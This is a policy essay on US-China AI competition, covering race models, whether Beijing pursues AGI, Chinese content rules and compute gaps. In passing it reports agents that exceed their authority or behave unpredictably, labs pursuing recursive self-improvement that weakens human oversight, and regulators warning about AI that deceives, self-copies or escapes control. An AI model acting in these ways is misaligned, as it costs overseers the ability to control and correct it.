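Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. If one runner starts half a mile from the finish and the other starts at the beginning, the one ahead should run. If both start level, they should agree to cancel the race. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States should respond to Chinese progress by seeking a truce rather than racing harder.

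Suppose the winner of the race gets 100, the loser gets 0, and a truce gives each side 60. China prefers a truce if its chance of winning is below 60 percent, and the West prefers one if China's chance is above 40 percent, so both want a truce only when China's chance is between 40 and 60 percent. While China is far behind, it has good reason to want a truce, but the West has little reason to agree to one. A Western slowdown could bring China's chance into that range, but if the slowdown continued until China's chance rose above 60 percent, China would no longer want a truce.

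Goldstein and Salib allow an exception for races with "momentum," in which each step ahead is worth more than the last. This could happen if AI sped up economic growth or its own development. The leader should then race harder the further ahead it is. Even so, two countries that are level would gain little from extra effort, because each could match the other's.

Without a truce, however, a close race may be the most dangerous kind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The winner's chance of avoiding disaster equals its safety level, which ranges from 0 to 1. If nobody knows how capable any team is, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative. The number of teams is n, μ is how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, and e is enmity, which is 1 if a team considers a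 rival's success as bad as a disaster. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving e to 0.5 reduces the two-team chance to zero.

Disaster becomes more likely when the teams know each other's strength. With two teams and both μ and the enmity e set to 1, the chance rises to two thirds. A leader who knows the size of its lead takes only as much care as the lead allows. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3 on the model's scale, the leader's safety level is 0.3. Halving the enmity doubles that level to 0.6. Amodei's condition that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead permits follows the same logic. The result doesn't show that inspections would be harmful, because the teams in the model have no agreement for inspectors to check.

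In the model, the risk p also seems to depend on how many countries are racing. A Western slowdown could make racing safer and so more tempting for China, which might have time to be careful if it raced alone. Suppose the risk were 50 percent if both China and the West raced but 30 percent if only one did. China would average 70 by racing against a restrained West, more than the 60 it would get by holding back.

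### Whether governments reason this way

Abraham and colleagues assume that countries direct their companies and agree about the risks, but they acknowledge that real decisions depend on more than simple payoffs. In China, the Politburo, the ministries and the labs may all value the outcomes differently. A lab's owners, for example, could make a fortune from coming first while suffering only a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe.

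Leaders may not consider the outcomes in the matrix. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. They also point out that states have grown complacent about nuclear war because it hasn't happened. Katzke and Futerman quote the political scientist Nathan Sears, who thought states' failure to eliminate threats to all humanity challenged the theory that they put survival first. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state may rationally run such a risk if it considers a rival the more likely threat.

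If China's leaders did not believe in superintelligence, they would lack the main reason to hold back, but also much of the reason to race. If they wanted AI mainly for industry, they might carry on with their existing plans without ever weighing the choice that the matrix describes.

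## Whether China is trying to be first to AGI

A country could lead in AI by building AGI first, by using AI more widely in its factories, hospitals and offices than other countries do, or by making its own chips and models so that no foreign government can cut off its supply. Chinese leaders often don't say which of these they mean when they speak of winning an advantage in AI.

Only a government trying to reach AGI first would have much reason to treat a Western slowdown as a chance to get ahead. A government that wanted to be free of American technology would keep building chip factories whatever Western labs did, because it fears US export controls.

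### What the official texts call for

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, Johnson (2025) argues that AGI has moved since 2017 from a research topic to an explicit goal of Chinese policy. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, instead calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" means convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. Between them, Johnson and Qian translate much of the official wording at issue.

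| Text | Operative wording or target | Does it name AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| State Council's AI plan, 2017 | "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" | Unclear, because the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI |
| Xi Jinping to the Politburo, 2018 | AI is "a key strategic lever" in global technological competition | No |
| City of Beijing's measures, 2023 | "exploring new paths toward AGI" | Yes |
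| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" | No |
| State Council's "AI+" Opinions, August 2025 | AI devices and agents to pass 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 | Not in the targets |
| Five-year plan for 2026–2030, March 2026 | "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" | Yes |

Under the 2017 plan, China aimed to reach a world-leading level in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030 and become a main centre of AI innovation. Building AGI first would meet that goal, but so would leading in robots, medical software and ordinary research. Johnson treats the plan's phrase about general AI as the origin of everything that followed. He also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI, although the phrase he quotes contains the same characters he translates as AGI elsewhere.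 Qian thinks readers could safely take the term to mean general-purpose AI in 2017 but no longer can, because the new five-year plan lists AGI separately from "general-purpose large models".

That distinction weakens part of Johnson's case. In June 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told its units to "coordinate the layout of general large models and industry-specific large models". Johnson takes this as a sign that AGI had entered the core of industrial strategy. If general large models and AGI are different, the ministry meant the kind of model companies already sell. He also says the AI+ Opinions make "applied AGI" a national benchmark. The passages he quotes call for scientific models, "AI-native enterprises" and AI agents in public administration, but none mentions AGI. China could meet the adoption targets with models a year behind the frontier.

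Johnson's better argument, which doesn't depend on vocabulary, is that the Party sees breakthroughs and adoption as two parts of one strategy. Breakthroughs would give China capabilities that nobody abroad could withhold, while adoption brings growth and public support. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products. If he is right, the choice between AGI and adoption is a false one. The argument is plausible, and it is a good reason not to treat every factory subsidy as proof that Beijing is indifferent to AGI. But it leaves open which aim Beijing would put first when the two conflict. They conflict when chips are scarce, because a chip answering patients' questions in a hospital can't also be training the next model.

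China's five-year plan suggests that AGI is a lower priority than chips and other technologies that American controls restrict. The plan calls for "extraordinary measures" on those technologies, but only says to "explore" AGI and doesn't mention it in the executive summary.

Local governments refer to AGI more freely. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose researchers try to build agents with a person's core mental abilities. Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI and ran a contest for more than 300 teams, with subsidies worth millions of dollars for some winners who moved their projects there. Inner Mongolia also held a contest, and Shanghai published a programme in April 2025 that divided AGI into fields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. The institute is a real attempt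 to build AGI, but much of the rest looks like regional development under a fashionable name. Beijing's 2023 measures, for example, cover shared computing, open training data and uses from medicine to self-driving cars, which a city would want even if it thought AGI would never be built.

### Where the state's money goes

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the House of Representatives in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He said they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology, much as they used computers and the internet. He described several Chinese races to make models cheaper to run, get people to use them, put AI into machines, and make chips at home. He said only the chip programme resembled the Manhattan Project. Robots and other "embodied" AI are a key target of a new $138 billion state venture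 capital fund, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators generate training data for robots.

These priorities fit Chan's reading well, but they don't rule out an interest in AGI. A government that wanted AGI and lacked chips would also begin with chips. Spending on robots is ambiguous too, because many prominent Chinese scientists see robots as part of the route to AGI. As Qian describes this route, engineers first build a model that handles images and sound as well as language. They then add a "world model", which predicts what will happen if the system acts. Finally, they give the system a body and train it on the results of its actions in the physical world. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI in roughly these terms, briefed Xi and the rest of the Politburo at their April 2025 session on AI.

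Qian thinks officials who fund robots want machines to make up for a low birth rate and a shrinking workforce, so AGI is probably not their goal. Scientists present their AGI research as a contribution to manufacturing or public services, and state-backed labs interpret the AI+ initiative broadly enough to cover it. The state may therefore be paying for some AGI research without having decided to pursue AGI.

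If Beijing decided to race, Qian expects it would pursue this embodied kind of intelligence rather than the self-improving software that American labs hope to build. Robots gather experience slowly, so the Chinese process would take much longer than the months that some American executives talk about. The theory also suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips, so it might lose its appeal if China could get more chips.

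The People's Liberation Army has its own uses for AI. Chinese military writers call the next form of war "intelligentised", meaning that AI finds targets, steers groups of drones and helps commanders decide faster than the enemy. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that such warfare was on the horizon, and did not mention AGI. Drones and targeting systems need models that are reliable, compact and available in wartime, so military demand mostly supports adoption and independence from foreign suppliers. That could change if generals came to believe that the first AGI would let its owner break into any enemy network.

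### What the companies want

The companies talk about AGI much more openly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the lab is betting on three routes to AGI: mathematics and code, natural language, and models that combine language with images and sound. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that "the ultimate goal" was superintelligence.

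Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, has gone furthest in planning for AGI. In July 2026 its founder, Tang Jie, told staff in a letter that the company would put AGI research ahead of short-term sales, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). Tang listed four priorities: tasks that take a long time, systems of autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance". Two days before the letter, Zhipu raised HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) by selling new shares and committed to spending it all by the end of 2027, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026). In June, Tang had told Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's best model by the end of the year, as Shen reported in *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (2026).

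"Self-training" is close to what American labs call recursive self-improvement, and by late 2026 Chinese developers were discussing it openly. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads model development at the electronics company Xiaomi, told a state-backed forum attended by senior policymakers that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the coming year and that a practical way to achieve it was already visible (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*). In November, Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI but warned that it would make human oversight harder (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", but he sounds less hurried than Tang. In June he dismissed worries that Tencent was behind and called the competition a "long-term game" (Deng,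 2026, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*).

Executives have commercial reasons to talk about pursuing AGI. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, described his route to AGI in an interview shortly before the company went public. Spending $4 billion in under eighteen months is better evidence than an interview, though it is a small fraction of what Microsoft spends on AI in a year.

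A lab's silence about AGI is also a poor guide to its aims. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, described a system that trains on records of its own work and found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian notes that neither used the term "recursive self-improvement", and the institute presented its work as a contribution to the state's adoption targets. Moonshot AI is also putting more effort into coding agents. A lab that only wants better and cheaper software has good reason to automate its own programming, and in doing so it builds much of what a race to AGI would require.

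Some of China's most influential technologists reject the goal of being first to AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, argues China should use AI to solve practical problems of development and leave Americans to pursue AGI. Gong Ke, who heads a state-linked institute on AI strategy, thinks getting useful AI to everyone matters more than the "grand narrative" of AGI.

### An American story?

The best-known argument that China isn't racing to AGI comes from the Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He and Loke published the full argument in The Wire China in 2025. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers didn't think AGI was imminent and regarded today's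 methods as a promising step that would probably not be enough. The top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. A 2024 resolution drafted by Xi and other Politburo members, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke treat as the leadership's manifesto, focuses on economic development and on freeing China from foreign technological "chokepoints". They also saw no sign of a large state investment in an AGI project.

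They argue that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using the spectre of Chinese AGI to justify it. Transformer's history of the race argument supports a similar conclusion, but it draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent evidence.

R. David Edelman, a former White House official, agrees with part of this. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a podcast discussion with Chan, he describes the race as mainly a way for Americans to justify policies after the fact. But he thinks it is "more baked into the dynamic in China", where he sees a political and economic imperative to compete. Much like Chan, who calls the Chinese attitude "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", he thinks American labs are chasing a prize while the Chinese government and its labs are chasing applications.

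Other analysts think this underestimates Beijing. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), states that the United States and China are racing to build AGI and that China's national government shares this goal with its companies and institutes. It also raises the possibility that building ever larger models is not the only or best route to AGI, in which case an observer who looks only for American-style training runs could miss a Chinese effort. In 2026, after the release of Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, another article in The Wire China said it was a mistake to infer from Beijing's emphasis on deployment that China does not take the prospect of AGI seriously.

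Those models show that Chinese labs work near the frontier. They are little evidence of the government's aims, because a lab that only wanted customers would build strong models too. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer in the Chinese race and a sceptic, sensibly considers policymakers, labs and investors separately, which reduces much of the disagreement. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Loke and Chan are mostly right about the central government, whose texts, budgets and targets put adoption and independence well ahead of AGI. CSET is right about DeepSeek and several of its rivals. What Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote about the leadership is slightly out of date, since the 2026 plan names AGI, but the plan only calls for exploring it and sets no target with a date and a budget.

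### Racing without a state project

Chinese companies could race to AGI with private money even without a Chinese Manhattan Project. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke count the lack of such a project as evidence that China isn't racing, but they also insist that American companies were racing with private money. According to Rendall and colleagues, a commission that advises Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI in 2024, which suggests that the United States had no such project at the time either.

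Some employees of Chinese AI companies already feel that they are in a race. Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code at DeepSeek, expected in September 2026 that AI would match this work within a year. Liu reasoned that slowing down or sabotaging DeepSeek's training would change nothing, because other companies' models would advance anyway, and so felt there was "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", as *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates it. Liu also wrote of not trusting Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI openly and cheaply. An American slowdown might ease the worry about Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would not ease the worry about other companies advancing as long as Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu kept going.

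The effect of a Western slowdown would still depend on whether companies or the state led China's race. Companies that already work as fast as their chips and capital allow could not speed up much, so they would mostly carry on as before if American labs slowed. For them to speed up substantially, Beijing would have to pool chips, fund larger training runs or direct engineers to a few chosen labs, which would depend on what Beijing wants.

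The Chinese state and its AI companies are also becoming harder to separate. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, and investors value it partly because they expect state support. That could make DeepSeek the obvious centre of a national effort. It could also give officials a say in how the lab uses its chips, including whether it uses them to pursue AGI.

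Beijing's aims could change. China had tried for decades to build a semiconductor industry, but American controls on Huawei and then on AI chips made this a national emergency. Its emphasis on AGI could rise as abruptly if leaders came to believe that AGI was close and that the United States would have it first. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy whom Qian quotes, was relieved in late 2025 that China did not seem AGI-pilled, but feared that if it came to that view late, it would have to spend more to catch up and might behave more dangerously. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Eric Xu of Huawei wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating, and said that China's model makers "may need to speed up their pace".

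A Western slowdown could make China more or less likely to race for AGI. If American labs stopped before AGI looked near, Chinese leaders might never see the demonstration that would persuade them to pursue it. But the labs would have to explain why they were stopping, and saying that AI was about to become powerful enough to escape human control might itself persuade Chinese leaders to pursue AGI.

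### AGI without superintelligence

In *Trump on superintelligence*, Jacques Thibodeau (jacquesthibs, 2026), who follows the Chinese debate on AI safety, reports the impression that Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. He expects that opinions could shift quickly. Asia Society similarly reports that Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", not as a conscious or godlike system. Wu's statement about Alibaba's ultimate goal is a clear exception. Thibodeau's description may not fit Zhipu either, because the profile of the company describes its safety work as a way to restrain AI once it surpasses human intelligence.

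If he is right about most of the others, coming first is worth less to them than it is to Amodei or Bessent. A company that expects AGI to be a very capable worker can build it six months after a rival and still sell it, perhaps more cheaply. It has less reason to speed up when a rival pauses, but also less reason to pause itself, since a capable worker doesn't seem likely to take over the world. Thibodeau suspects that this belief shapes how Chinese companies think about risk. A lab that regards recursive self-improvement as ordinary engineering would see automating its own research as a way to save time and money, and a Western warning about an intelligence explosion would give it little reason to stop.

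## Whether China's content rules and algorithm filing slow its AI

Before a Chinese company can offer a chatbot to the public, it has to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), whose main concern is what the chatbot will say. If this process delays the training of new models, and not just their release, the West could slow by a similar amount and keep its lead.

### From training data to public release

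*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes how Beijing regulated algorithms and chatbots earlier than most governments. Its first rules took effect in March 2022 and cover recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos or news items each user sees. Companies whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file details of their algorithms with the CAC. Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, voices and video, followed in January 2023. They require providers to verify users' identities and label material that might mislead people.

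The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which cover chatbots, took effect on 15 August 2023. They require providers to obtain training data lawfully and keep their models' output in line with "core socialist values". Providers of services that could sway public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

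In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, spelled out what the assessment involves. Under TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the work begins before training. The company samples each source of data, such as a website, and rejects it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples again after collecting the data and filters whatever it keeps. Then it runs these tests:

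| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Result it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96 percent clean |
| Training data, checked by software | A tenth of all the data | At least 98 percent clean |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95 percent |
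| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5 percent |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. The others include discrimination, breaches of copyright or privacy, and serious errors in sensitive fields such as medicine. The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and heroes, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about China.

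The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal matters sign the report, and the company applies through the CAC's local office. The procedure is called a filing but works much like a licence, because the company is not supposed to open the service to the public without it. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register the app locally. Since September 2025, providers have also had to mark AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

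Most of these tests moved into a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in November 2025. The standard keeps the 5 percent limit on bad data and the 90 percent pass rate as requirements, but moves the other figures in the table to an appendix "for reference". It also drops an earlier ban on training with information the authorities have blocked. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted it, so some of the companies that have to pass the tests also helped write them.

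Hundreds of companies now get through this process. By the end of October 2026, they had completed filings for 1,245 services and registered 955 apps built on filed models, according to the CAC's announcement, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Four months earlier, the totals were 988 and 598, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The CAC completed 120 filings in May and June and 133 in September and October, or about two a day. The system can evidently handle many models, though the totals don't measure how long each company waited or how many gave up.

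### The 2026 rules on agents and companions

In 2026 regulators turned to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a taxi or planning a factory's production. According to the state news agency Xinhua, three ministries issued joint guidance that lists 19 typical uses for agents, and standards bodies published seven national standards on how agents connect with one another (周, 王 and 李, *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业*, 2026). The guidance promotes agents as much as it restrains them. In November the industry ministry announced closer control over which agent devices may connect to telecoms networks (中新网, *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, 2026). Agents that come pre-installed on phones will need a permit (人民网, *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了*, 2026).

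Stricter rules apply to AI companions, services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Since 15 July 2026, their providers may not aim to replace users' social lives or make users dependent, and must warn those who seem addicted. Customer service, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt if they involve no lasting emotional interaction, according to 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). A University of Cologne blog adds that providers need a security assessment when they launch, make major technical changes, or pass a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

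On the day these rules took effect, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's biggest chatbots, were due to shut down the personalised agents that some users had treated as long-term companions. This is the clearest case of a lost feature, but the rules may not be the only cause. ByteDance called it a "product adjustment", and an analyst quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) thought the companies also wanted to spend less on products that made little money. Only one of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October was a human-like service.

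### What the rules slow

The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude research and a company's internal use of AI, as the law firm Han Kun (2023) pointed out. A Chinese lab therefore doesn't have to file anything if it trains a frontier model and only uses it internally, even to write the code for the next model. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is the one that worries Amodei most.

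The exemption is less useful to a lab that plans to sell the model later, because the lab must clean its data before training begins. But labs everywhere already filter their data for quality, and one more filter adds little computation. A model needs about two calculations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside it) to process a fragment of a word, and about six to train on it. A filter with 100 million parameters would therefore add about a thousandth to the computation needed to train a model that uses 37 billion at a time, as DeepSeek's V3 did. The manual checks also take little work. One person spending two minutes on each item could review 4,000 pieces of data, 1,000 answers and 600 refusal questions in about five weeks, and a large company could finish sooner by assigning more people.

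Companies also have to write thousands of test questions, maintain an up-to-date list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, and employ people to monitor the service. The expense matters to a start-up but is trivial for a company as well funded as Zhipu.

Delay is harder to measure. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to everybody only on 31 August, two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. Part of that five-month wait came from being first, since nobody could complete a procedure that didn't exist yet. Apple waited much longer. It launched its AI features, Apple Intelligence, in the United States in October 2024, but Chinese regulators reportedly approved them only in July 2026, with Baidu and Alibaba as partners (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). A test version was due in October, after what *Tim Cook announces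 major Apple Intelligence update for China* (The News International, 2026) calls years of regulatory delays. But Apple is a foreign company, and Baidu and Alibaba had been selling their own chatbots in the meantime, so Apple's wait is better evidence of how China treats foreign AI than of how fast Chinese labs can release theirs.

Even a substantial wait before each release would hardly change China's pace. A two-month wait would delay every model equally, so the time between releases would stay the same, as would g in the earlier formula. A lab would lose some revenue and user feedback, but it could use the chips not yet serving customers to train its next model. Companies also don't have to repeat the filing for every improvement, since the standard lets them re-test models themselves after major updates. The wait would matter more for estimates of the West's lead. Chinese labs would be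 two months closer than they appeared from their public models, unless American labs held their own models back for as long.

Little evidence suggests that censorship has made Chinese models much less capable. Kimi K3, built by a lab that works under these rules, matched the best American models in coding. It trailed them by more in mathematics, but political filters can't easily explain that gap because proofs rarely involve politics. Censorship could do more harm to a model meant to advise on politics or recent history.

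Adoption has also kept growing quickly. The share of Chinese businesses using agents rose from 17.3 percent at the end of 2024 to 40.3 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a survey cited by 周 and colleagues. The experts in their Xinhua report say that agents still fail at long tasks, leak private data, exceed their authority or behave unpredictably, and that many companies have not earned back their investment. None of these experts blames the filing system, but Xinhua would be unlikely to publish that criticism.

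In *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), the think tank CSET questions how closely developers will follow the standards while they rush to release new models. If developers ignore many of the requirements, the rules slow them even less than the arithmetic implies.

### Could the state that humbled Alibaba stop a training run?

Between 2020 and 2022 the Chinese government did its technology companies far more damage than any content rule has. In November 2020 it halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by Alibaba's payments affiliate Ant Group, two days before trading was to begin. The following April regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. In July 2021 the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company sold shares in New York. The same month the government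 banned for-profit tutoring of children in core school subjects, which destroyed most of the tutoring industry. Investors in Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars.

A government that accepted those losses could presumably stop a few labs from training larger models. Frontier training needs thousands of chips in a small number of data centres, so it should be easier to police than a tutoring industry with companies in every city. But it is less visible from outside. Anyone with a phone could see that Didi had disappeared from the app stores, whereas if Beijing publicly ordered a lab to stop a training run, the lab could secretly continue it, with or without Beijing's permission.

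The crackdown is strong evidence that Beijing can stop companies it regards as a problem, but weak evidence that it would come to see its best AI labs that way and want to stop frontier training. Its targets were finance, consumer apps and tutoring, which the government thought had grown too powerful or drew money and talent away from more useful work. The government was promoting chips and AI at the same time.

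Beijing also ended the campaign when the economy slowed in 2022. That April, the Politburo promised to support internet companies again. Beijing has been similarly flexible with AI. The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures would have made providers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final text only requires them to take effective measures to improve it, and Han Kun found the final version more tolerant of immature services throughout. The State Council also listed a draft of a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but dropped it from the plan for 2025, the year DeepSeek released R1.

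Beijing might therefore relax its rules again if the West slowed. This adds little to the China objection, because the rules hardly slow training and lifting them wouldn't speed it up much. Chinese companies would get their products to customers somewhat sooner and free up some staff, but they wouldn't get any more chips.

### The law that Beijing now promises

In 2026 the government changed direction again. In July the NDRC promised to speed up work on the AI law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), and it repeated the promise on 3 November. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its high-technology department, said China would set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Developers would have to manage risks more carefully and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities. To lighten the burden, Wang also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes,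 in which companies can try out products under looser rules, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026).

The words "life cycle" could matter because existing rules mostly take effect when a company prepares to serve the public. A standard for a model's whole life could also cover its training and its use inside the lab, which would make it the first binding Chinese rule able to slow frontier development directly. It could equally just add paperwork about training data. The announcement, as 凤凰网 reports it, sets no date and no limit on how capable a model may become. The next day, 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

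Chinese scholars have written drafts of their own. One updated in 2025 added protection for whistleblowers and broadened ethics reviews, according to *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy. Whistleblowers would be especially useful for discovering unreleased models, which the filing system doesn't cover. But the government doesn't have to adopt these proposals.

Beijing renewed its promise of a law while American labs were still ahead and the dispute over slowing them was at its height. This counts somewhat against the idea that it always loosens its rules under competitive pressure. Promises of transition periods and sandboxes suggest that it still doesn't want the law to burden its companies much.

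### Control and speed

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, offered an explanation for this pattern in a September 2026 essay, "Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?" Lee argues that Americans are weighing speed against safety, asking how much progress to give up to avoid a disaster. Chinese officials, in Lee's view, are instead weighing speed against control, and ask how much progress they can allow without weakening the Party's control.

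China's binding rules fit this description well. The 2024 document requires at least 200 forbidden keywords for each of the eight risks under core socialist values, at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, and none for the other risks. Its list of 31 risks does not include an AI deceiving its developers or escaping their control. TC260 did tell companies to "exercise caution" toward AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it attached no test to this warning, and the warning does not appear in the 2025 standard's requirements. TC260 discusses such dangers in a separate, voluntary governance framework.

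The distinction is harder to apply because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and CSET's translators had to choose between them throughout both standards. An official who promises *anquan* might mean reliable software, protection from hackers or political stability. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally, even when both sides use the same English words.

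Some evidence suggests that China's concerns about AI go beyond political control. Its rules on AI companions address loneliness and addiction, which threaten users more than they threaten the Party. In an interview that China Media Project published in 2024, an expert said that Chinese leaders now saw AI governance as a matter of national power, and no longer mainly as one of managing public opinion, which they could leave to the CAC. The expert pointed to a Party decision that year that called for a system to supervise AI safety and, unusually for such a senior document, used "safety" to mean public safety rather than control of content. By September 2026 even the CAC was warning about loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology, according to Wagner and Lindblad (2026), in *AI Safety in China*.

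People in China can also read arguments about AI safety in the Western sense. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a study of more than 60 items in mainland media about four Western essays on advanced AI. Many of the items summarised the warnings accurately and with urgency, though they often avoided discussing Party control and the rivalry with the United States. So China has some debate about safety, but censorship limits it. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) argues that people are quiet because of control, not because they consent.

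Lee's distinction therefore describes the rules better than the full range of Chinese officials' and experts' worries. It is also compatible with Beijing holding back. If Chinese leaders came to fear losing control of frontier models, they could order a halt without first having to win a public argument, but China's censorship makes it less likely that anyone would warn them in time.

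## The compute shortage as a limit on China's pace

A shortage of advanced chips slows China's AI labs, while the country's content rules barely do. Labs use chips to run many smaller experiments that show which methods work, and then to train the final model. They now also use copies of their existing models to do research, so more chips let them do more of that research as well as run more experiments. Labs can't use chips for either purpose while those chips are serving customers.

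Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that clever methods can't replace compute because labs need compute to discover them. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Chinese labs and wants tighter export controls, but Chinese labs' work gives the conclusion some support. These labs have had to become unusually efficient, according to Brookings. Many of their models use only some of their parameters for each word, and the labs compress models by storing the numbers less precisely. They also publish many of their methods, so American labs can adopt them. As Epoch AI points out, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if both sides gain equally from the same method.

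### Nine to one

Parrack's estimate for the research group Forethought, nine to one in America's favour, is at the high end. RAND gave the United States 77 percent of compute and China 12 percent in 2025, or about six to one, and Freedom Frequency puts the ratio at roughly seven to one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis of American technology controls from December 2026, forecasts six or seven to one in 2027. That forecast compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms.

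American companies are also spending far more. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $163 billion each, which is about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure.

The gap between individual labs is smaller. In Parrack's comparison of a leading American lab with a Chinese lab whose models are equally capable, 3.5 times the compute makes the American lab's research 1.9 times as fast. Extra chips can't speed up everything, because researchers often have to see the result of one experiment before they design the next. Since 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, a rough rule is that a lab needs four times the compute to work twice as fast.

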